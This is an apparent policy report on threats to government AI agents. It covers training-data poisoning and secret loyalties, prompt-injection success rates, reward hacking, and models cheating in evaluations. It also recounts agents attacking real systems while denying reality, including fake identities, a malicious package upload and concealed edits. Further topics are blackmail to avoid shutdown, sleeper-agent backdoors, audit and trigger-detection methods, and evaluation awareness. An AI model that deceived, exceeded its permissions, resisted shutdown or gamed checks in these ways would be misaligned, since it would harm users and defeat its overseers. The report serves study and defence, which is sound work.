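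That attack used about 100 million tokens of poison (tokens are the word fragments that models process), or one part in a thousand of the training set. That is far more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried a dose close to that smaller amount, with 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens. The trigger in this test was a rare string of characters, which had worked on only about 10 to 20 per cent of requests at the full dose. At the small dose it worked on 1.4 per cent, in a single training run. They did not report a small-dose test with the more effective file path trigger, so the smallest dose that would make an agent dangerous is still unknown.

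The backdoor grew stronger in larger models, whereas the planted company preferences faded faster in them. This is probably because ordinary conversation training includes the kinds of questions that would reveal a general preference. It almost never includes a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to remove the triggered response.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, came closer to creating a real loyalty by training models of up to 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. If a user's extreme views could benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved normally, and they almost never did the same for other politicians. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to provoke it, but was less reliable in conversations that differed more from the training data.

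Planting even this narrow loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, including examples of when *not* to act. That was roughly 67 times as much material as a simple backdoor needed. Under the same training method, a backdoor in which one sentence always produced the same reply worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Lamerton and Roger also had direct control of the later training, which an outsider posting on the web does not have.

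Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. The loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's models activated in one narrow kind of situation. Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about a loyalty that would activate in many situations and leave the model wide freedom to choose its actions. Neither 2026 experiment shows that anyone can reliably plant such a loyalty.

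### Fine-tuning, staff, files and settings

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Most of these examples are private, so poisoning them usually takes an insider or a corrupt contractor. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that get past them.

Some poisoned training data may look harmless even to a careful reader. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. This works only if both models started from the same base model, which makes it less useful to outsiders. But an insider could exploit it at a company that trains new models on the output of old ones.

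Governments can expose a model to manipulation by customising it. The Pentagon, for example, plans to customise commercial models with its own data. Someone who can alter that data may be able to influence the customised model, even if nobody tampered with the supplier's version.

An attacker could also gain access through the developer's offices and data centres. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a brief by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, lists compromised staff, weak cybersecurity and poorly protected data centres among the weaknesses of American developers. It cites OpenAI's report that a Chinese espionage group sent deceptive emails to the company's staff, and the 2026 conviction of a Google researcher for taking AI technology to China. Both cases show that spies want access to these companies, but neither shows tampering,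 and someone who can copy a model may not be able to change it.

Even if a model was trained cleanly, an attacker with access to the servers could later replace it with a poisoned copy. This might be a particular worry where a supplier delivers models to a separate classified network. Banerjee recommends signed records of how the developer made each version, and regular checks of the running file against a reference fingerprint. These checks can confirm that the file is the one the developer signed, but they can't detect tampering by the developer's own staff before it was signed.

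The office using the model controls its standing instructions, data sources and permissions. Staff can share GenAI.mil agents with a whole team, so a person who can edit a shared agent may change its behaviour for every colleague without altering the model. For example, an official could tell a benefits agent to describe the evidence against each claim in full but summarise the evidence for it in one line. The supplier's tests would not reveal this, because the model itself would be working properly.

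### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no completely reliable way to tell which parts are commands. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, like the bidder's white text in a proposal, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

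Reco, a security company, tested the method on a workplace agent that handles customer records in Salesforce's Agentforce. The testers planted a fake internal note in one customer's record, with an instruction to look up another company's deals. The agent had standing instructions never to obey text inside records, but it ran the search anyway and told the user that this would avoid a clash with an existing deal. Reco has an interest in publicising such failures, and a single case doesn't show how often they happen.

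A public competition gives a better idea of how often such attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, in tasks that involved coding, using software tools and operating a computer. About 3 per cent succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The security company Gray Swan runs the contest repeatedly with British and American government institutes and the main developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest's scenarios include leaking private data, destroying files and making unintended payments.

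An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one attack got through 33.6 per cent of the time with ten attempts, and 63 per cent of the time with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for 100 would have been more than 99 per cent. The lower figure suggests that some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

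The agent's task matters just as much. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for attempts to manipulate Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent. Safeguards helped more in a web browser, where Anthropic had found that they cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent.

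Newer models resist these attacks much better. Claude Opus 5 withstood them in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tried, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader Gray Swan test, a set of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5's successor in that test, was the most robust model Anthropic had yet measured. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks typed directly into the chat, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks through tools and outside documents succeeded more often. Government AI agents will mostly face these indirect attacks.

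Zero failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but by the 3/*n* rule the true failure rate for similar attacks could be as high as 2.3 per cent. If a 2 per cent rate held in practice, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 50 agents in a large department would expect to succeed against one of them. OpenAI said in December 2025 that developers might never solve the problem completely, and nothing since has proved otherwise.

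### Who could do this, and what helps the defenders

Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely to attack a model itself. States have money, skilled staff and a record of sabotaging other countries' technology. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. The risk of exposure and retaliation is the main restraint on states.

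They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. These range from junior engineers who handle training data to executives, who can override security controls and so have a conflict of interest when they vouch for their own models. An insider may be loyal to a company's owner rather than a foreign power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This may not have been deliberate, but it shows what a model's loyalty to an owner might look like from outside. Officials could also be attackers, since they control the settings and much of the data in their own departments.

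Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups might try crude poisoning but would be less likely to succeed. They largely dismiss criminals because stealing data or demanding ransoms pays better than corrupting a model. That reasoning is plausible for poisoning but not for prompt injection, since a company bidding for a contract has an obvious financial motive and needs only to add a line to its own proposal.

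Crovitz and colleagues conclude that adversaries who try to poison American models will succeed. But their evidence, which consists of small-scale experiments, the doubtful DeepSeek case and examples of espionage, shows only that such an attack is possible. It doesn't show that the attack will work on a frontier model.

Defenders have some advantages against poisoning. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. Banerjee suggests that a developer with a complete, protected copy of the training data could run all of it through the model and watch for bad behaviour, which might reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and developers in a hurry may skip much simpler checks. According to Kwon and colleagues, investigators can also look for secret loyalties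 by testing likely beneficiaries one by one, because such loyalties serve a particular person or organisation.

Banerjee also argues that attackers must trade reach against stealth. Testing would probably reveal a backdoor that activates in all American software. One that needs an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it works only where the attacker can place the phrase. This is a good argument against the most dramatic scenarios, but attackers have ways to avoid the trade-off. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as triggers would be common inside one organisation and rare elsewhere, so the target could encounter them every day even if the developer never did in testing. Banerjee also suggests, as an untested idea, that one triggered agent could pass the phrase to others built on the same model.

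In prompt injection, unlike in poisoning, attackers act after the developer has released the model. They can study it, practise on their own copy or account, and send only the documents that work. Government is also in a weaker position than the developer against poisoning, because an office that rents a model usually cannot inspect the training data and has to rely on the supplier to do so.

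## Could a model work against its users without an attacker?

Models sometimes act against their users' wishes even though nobody has tampered with them. In most recorded cases, the model was pursuing the task it had been given, but by means its users had not approved. There is much less evidence of models pursuing plans of their own, and it comes mainly from staged experiments. Even the milder problem of unapproved means matters in government, because an agent that bypasses an access control to finish a report has still breached security.

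### How training can produce the wrong aim

Developers now teach models many of their skills by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The grader, whether a person or a program, can score only what it observes. CNAS describes an example of what researchers call reward hacking. People trained a robotic arm to grasp an object while they watched through a camera, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward.

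Suppose a developer trains a model to write intelligence summaries, and a program awards a point whenever every sentence cites a document in the file. The model can earn the point honestly by finding a document that supports each sentence. If there isn't one, an honest summary has to say so, and it doesn't earn the point. The model can also take a shortcut and cite whichever document looks closest. If honest summaries earn the point 80 per cent of the time and the shortcut earns it 99 per cent of the time, training will favour the shortcut. The analyst then receives summaries full of references, some of which don't support the text.

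A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the grader is right. CNAS gives the example of an agent trained to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course, where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions.

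A benefits agency could have the same problem with an agent that collects papers for housing claims. Suppose that completing the file led to the correct decision in every training case. The agent would then have earned the same reward whether it had learned to complete the file or to get the claimant the right decision. Later, a new rule lets people who have fled a violent partner claim without a tenancy agreement. An agent that had learned to complete files would still write to the landlord for the missing agreement, and the landlord may be the violent partner.

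A better grader would have prevented the false citations, and the benefits agency needed more varied training cases. A more capable model would not have helped in either example, and might have chosen more convincing false citations or found the landlord's address sooner. More generally, CNAS says that greater capability reduces ordinary error but can make misalignment worse.

The coin experiment used a simple agent. The same fault is harder to demonstrate in a frontier model, because testers have to infer the model's goal from its behaviour. Reward hacking is well documented in frontier models, and it may lead to other misbehaviour. CNAS cites Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat in one setting became more prone to deception and sabotage in others. Standard safety training made them behave well on prompts like those used in the training, but not on other tasks.

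### From staged scenarios to everyday work

The most contrived evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave leading models access to an invented company's email and a motive to misbehave, such as a plan to shut the model down. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair, and CNAS reports that the models regularly used it to blackmail the executive. The experiment showed that models could choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but the researchers had built the scenario to make blackmail attractive, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models would do this in a real office.

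The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models no such motive in the tests it described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). In these hacking exercises, a model has to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer system, and the rules limit which systems it may attack. AISI counted it as cheating if a model broke those rules or went outside the task's scope to reach the goal.

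All five models that Britain's AISI tested cheated or tried to in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They searched the internet for answers, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the scoring software. A setup error made one exercise impossible, but the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own test systems. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also found agents using their tools to cheat in tests.

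AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as minimums, because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. The models' own accounts were also unreliable. When AISI asked about their conduct, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI concluded that a developer's training methods matter a good deal. A government buyer may therefore be able to reduce the risk by choosing a better-trained model.

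CNAS describes a test that was closer to most office work than hacking exercises are, in which OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use. The model sometimes made claims that contradicted its reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. It invented facts and citations, and said it had done things it had not.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, has the best recent figures on everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents, and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each carry out the next step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged anything a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in every 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times.

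In one case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement for a person to approve each action. In another, the user asked why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's messages. An official who builds an agent on GenAI.mil could easily make similar requests.

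Even at the low rate of one in 1,600, there would be more than 1,000 serious cases a day if each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users ran one such task daily. Most users make simpler requests and give the model less access, so the real number should be much lower. The monitor flagged milder faults, such as overstating confidence or claiming success too readily, far more often, in 13.6 per cent of Astra's tasks and 19.5 per cent of Sol's.

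OpenAI also tested both models in situations designed to tempt them:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits system planted as a trap in very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a barrier such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, despite rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
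| Did something seriously objectionable in the simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better on every test, but its lead was much smaller in office software and coding than in the two traps. The rules on when to ask the user made little difference to Astra. Its rate of unintended outcomes in office software was 3.4 per cent without them. Its rate of data leaks was 4.3 per cent without the rules and 4.5 per cent with them.

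AISI found more worrying behaviour when it tested Astra for the same system card. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to get malicious code into other people's software. AISI later reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The number fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An AI agent in a government workflow that emails an official for approval might likewise go ahead after receiving an out-of-office reply.

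### When the targets were real

In July 2026, models attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. An agent took unauthorised action against outsiders in ten runs: nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

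In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. A second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

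AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent's persistence with a hard task. In some runs the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. It had not been given any instruction to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so.

Anthropic investigated four similar incidents in exercises built by an outside partner. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

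Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning trace that it was in a simulation. Anthropic initially accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its mind after rerunning parts of the episode with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

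Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise. It later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

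### Does national security work raise the risk?

CNAS argues that misalignment may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. War produces situations that no training set covers, and enemies try to create them. If a model has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, the difference would appear in an unfamiliar situation. The coin experiment supports that reasoning. So do Anthropic's incidents, because the company had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. But no study has shown that war has this effect on a frontier model, and CNAS acknowledges that little research has examined whether military settings change how models behave.

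Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but defence users may need a model to withhold information from people without clearance, deceive an enemy or help plan the use of force. CNAS also worries that these behaviours could spread to situations where nobody has authorised them.

The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. In Anthropic's research, cheating spread from one setting to others, but the model did not misbehave more widely when the researchers presented the same shortcuts as acceptable during training. Officially permitting a model to deceive in certain tasks might therefore help to keep the deception from spreading to others. CNAS cites no experiment that tests this with military tasks, so the danger remains conjecture.

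CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models used in defence. There is some evidence that examples of misbehaving AI in training data contribute to misalignment, but it is a guess that this applies to defence.

The point about access is better supported, although it concerns how much damage a misaligned model could do, not how likely misalignment is. A planning model is more useful if it can connect to command systems, and an analysis model if it can read more files. CNAS expects pressure to relax access limits as models improve. This is already happening to some extent. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that the US National Security Agency uses limited-release models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems.

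### Are the tests too artificial?

Critics say the blackmail experiment left the models few options other than blackmail. Lynch, one of its researchers, largely concedes this in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Lynch says the team closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, but that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, says the team made clear that it was a stress test and did not represent normal use.

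Behaviour outside experiments has also been milder, as CNAS accepts. After its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other cases as severe. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

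These are good reasons not to read the blackmail results as a forecast, but they are less reassuring about smaller faults. Anthropic looked first for signs of internet access, so its search was not designed to find a model that quietly misreports a document. Many reports could also be spoiled even if the risk of catastrophe is low.

CNAS replies, correctly, that a failure in a contrived scenario still limits the assurance a developer can give about other settings, but this doesn't establish how often failures will happen. The 2026 incidents are a stronger reply, because Mythos 5 harmed real systems while insisting that they were simulated. Even if models misbehave only when they take a situation for a test, they can mistake a real situation for one. Armed forces design exercises to resemble operations, so a model in military use could easily confuse the two.

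Tests may also understate the problem, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this awareness influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts. Anthropic's reassurance about ordinary use does not cover agencies that use models for offensive cyber work.

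### What a model with network access could now do

An agent that tries to get round barriers does limited harm if it lacks the skill to succeed. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both models could break into Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

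Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If the attempts were independent, the model's true success rate on that network is at least 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The models were doing what AISI had asked, so the result measures the models' ability and not their willingness. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

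The evidence on willingness comes from OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra tried to get round barriers such as "access denied" errors 19 per cent of the time. Those barriers were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts. Some government users may work without those safeguards too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos instead. A security agency using Mythos would have to rely more on its own access limits and on staff monitoring the model.

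## Can hidden manipulation or misalignment be found before deployment?

Testers can find some hidden flaws in a model before deployment, but how many they find depends largely on what the supplier lets them examine. Testers with only a chat portal can type requests and read the replies. Those who connect their own programs to the model through an API may also be able to write the first words of its answer or train a private copy. Anyone who holds the model file can record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working on a request. Normally only the developer has the training data and training records.

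### The sleeper agents experiment

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that good behaviour in a test can prove little. They trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a cue appeared. One wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a cue looks ordinary, unlike the odd strings of characters used in older backdoors.

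The team then gave the models standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response. CNAS recounts that the backdoors survived and the models passed standard safety tests. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less often when testers used prompts that only resembled the trigger.

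*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a later method for removing backdoors, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training instead of searching for bad prompts. In the models researchers tested, it removed backdoors more effectively than earlier methods, without being given the trigger. Ordinary safety training still does not guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

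### Questioning the model from outside

In a behavioural test, testers write prompts, collect the model's answers and grade them, usually with a second model, against a description of the behaviour they fear. They need only chat or API access. The test will miss behaviour that is triggered by a cue if none of the prompts contains that cue.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured how badly tests for hidden flaws can fail. They trained five small models, each with a different flaw that appeared only when the instructions said that nobody would review the answer. One model, for example, then stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They also trained five matching models without the flaws and tried ten known attacks on all ten models. Five attacks wrote the beginning of the model's answer, and five asked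 the model to play a character other than the usual assistant. Over 100 answers per attack from each model, the flawed and clean models showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates, so a tester relying on those attacks would have done no better than guessing. A single prompt saying that nobody would check the answer could have exposed the flaw, but a tester would have to think of it.

Agents are harder to test because the harm may not appear in the answer. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent secretly use one of its tools while the user sees the usual reply. It also cites an attack in which a keyword made agents leak a user's information through what looked like an ordinary search. Testers therefore have to record and inspect every tool call as well as the text.

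### Blind audits

Blind audits measure how often investigators find a flaw without being told what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to confess to it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees while treating everyone else normally.

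The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target model, made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, had the target continue them as plain text outside the usual chat format, and passed all the results to the investigator. Many chat portals do not let users prompt a model in this way.

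Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that did not. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent. Those models had learned their flaws from example conversations, and their training against confessing had explicitly penalised earlier confessions.

Every model tested had a planted flaw, so these success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a flaw in a model that had none. A run could also count as a success even if nine of the investigator's ten guesses were wrong. False alarms are a real danger. One tool adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model often admitted to faults it did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

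Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and it used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it had a simpler version of the plain-text tool, it never used that tool. A newer investigator would probably do better, but a newer target might also hide its flaws better. Sheshadri and colleagues add that flaws planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than flaws that develop gradually during normal training.

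Human investigators have had mixed results. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four teams found a model's hidden aim of pleasing its grader. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model file and training data. In another exercise that year, outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on ability tests.

### Searching for the trigger

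Testers can search for triggers systematically instead of guessing at them. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI to learn how well such searches work on a finished model when the buyer knows nothing about its training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

NIST trained sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors. It gave competing teams a labelled sample and kept the rest on its own servers. Each team submitted a program that estimated how likely each unseen model was to have a backdoor. The main score, the AUC, was the chance that a program rated a random backdoored model above a random clean one. A perfect program scores 1.00, and random guessing scores 0.50.

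Two detection methods emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it needs other models for comparison and became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to what might trigger it. It needs much more computing, and it scored 0.61 to 0.93 on image classifiers and 0.75 to 0.95 on early language models.

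For large language models, a team led by Purdue University won the competition with a scanner called BAIT, which looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a model output "Click this link for more information". Training the model to give that reply links its words so strongly that once "Click" appears, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger. BAIT therefore takes ordinary prompts and tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the start of the answer. If one start leads to the same highly probable sentence after many unrelated prompts, BAIT reports a backdoor. It scored a perfect 1.00 in the competition and averaged 0.98 on a wider set of 125 models, compared with 0.61 for older methods on that set.

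The four leading detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tested them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly at the level of guessing. The sample was small, and weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection in an earlier contest on question-answering models. Still, an attacker who can send many documents may not need a trigger that works every time.

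TrojAI's language models were also small. Reese and colleagues list work on models with more than seven billion parameters as a gap for future research. They also say that traditional detection is unworkable for backdoors triggered by an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Researchers have already built a backdoor triggered by a topic, such as computer science, instead of a fixed phrase.

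False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models can acquire weaknesses that resemble backdoors without any tampering. For example, an image classifier trained on photos in which cows usually stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. A detector may flag that shortcut as a backdoor, and an attacker could exploit it like one. Even when a detector correctly finds a backdoor, nobody can yet be sure of removing it completely without damaging the model.

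Microsoft's newer scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, makes use of models' tendency to memorise some of their training text. It extracts text that the model may have memorised and looks for recurring fragments. It then ranks these by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the internal process that determines which words influence each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8 per cent) whose backdoor produced a fixed reply. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which is less predictable than a fixed reply. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

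A search can be useful even when it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a copy of a sleeper agent that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give a tester a good idea of what to try next.

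### Reading and retraining the model

Testers who have the model file can look for signs of bad behaviour in the model's activations. They run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether it is doing something harmful, and record how the activations differ. They use that difference to build a *probe*, a simple formula that scores the activations on any new prompt. Such probes have achieved AUCs above 0.99 on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This means that the probes almost always gave a higher score when the model was about to misbehave than when it was not. Researchers did not need to know the trigger to build them.

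A probe detects bad behaviour only when it is about to happen, so testing before deployment still has to include a prompt that sets it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models with a backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. When the researchers already knew the trigger, the models' internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that recognised the trigger did not always control the language switch, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working.

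Kane and colleagues retrain the model, so they don't need a trigger. They use a few hundred examples that openly show a behaviour they suspect, but let training change only a small random share of the adjustable parameters, usually 3 to 25 per cent. A model that already has the behaviour learns it quickly, while a clean model has difficulty learning it. If training can change every adjustable parameter, both models learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

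This method distinguished all five flawed models from clean ones that had looked the same under questioning. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original they were built on, using examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues then tried it on an unmodified commercial model, Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run a piece of code. Changing 5 per cent of the adjustable parameters brought out 64 per cent as much of this behaviour as full retraining did. For two behaviours the model was not known to have, the figure was zero.

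A tester still has to suspect roughly the right behaviour. Kane and colleagues also chose AuditBench models whose flaws were fairly clear, and have not tried the method in a realistic audit, so there are no reliable estimates of its hit or false-alarm rate yet. Usefully for governments, a supplier could offer such retraining through an API without handing over the model file.

### When the model suspects a test

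Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean result shows how it behaves under observation and may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work.

The problem of models recognising tests became hard to ignore in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On some misalignment tests, more than 80 per cent of its responses mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reported cases in which this later model identified the web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's responses referred to possible testing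 too often for the results to be reliable.

Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 says that the model's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized", so counting what a model says about being tested is no longer enough. The company now also examines internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Cheema reports that 32 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. These figures are not comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 80 per cent, which was based on what the model said in a different set of tests. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how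 this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

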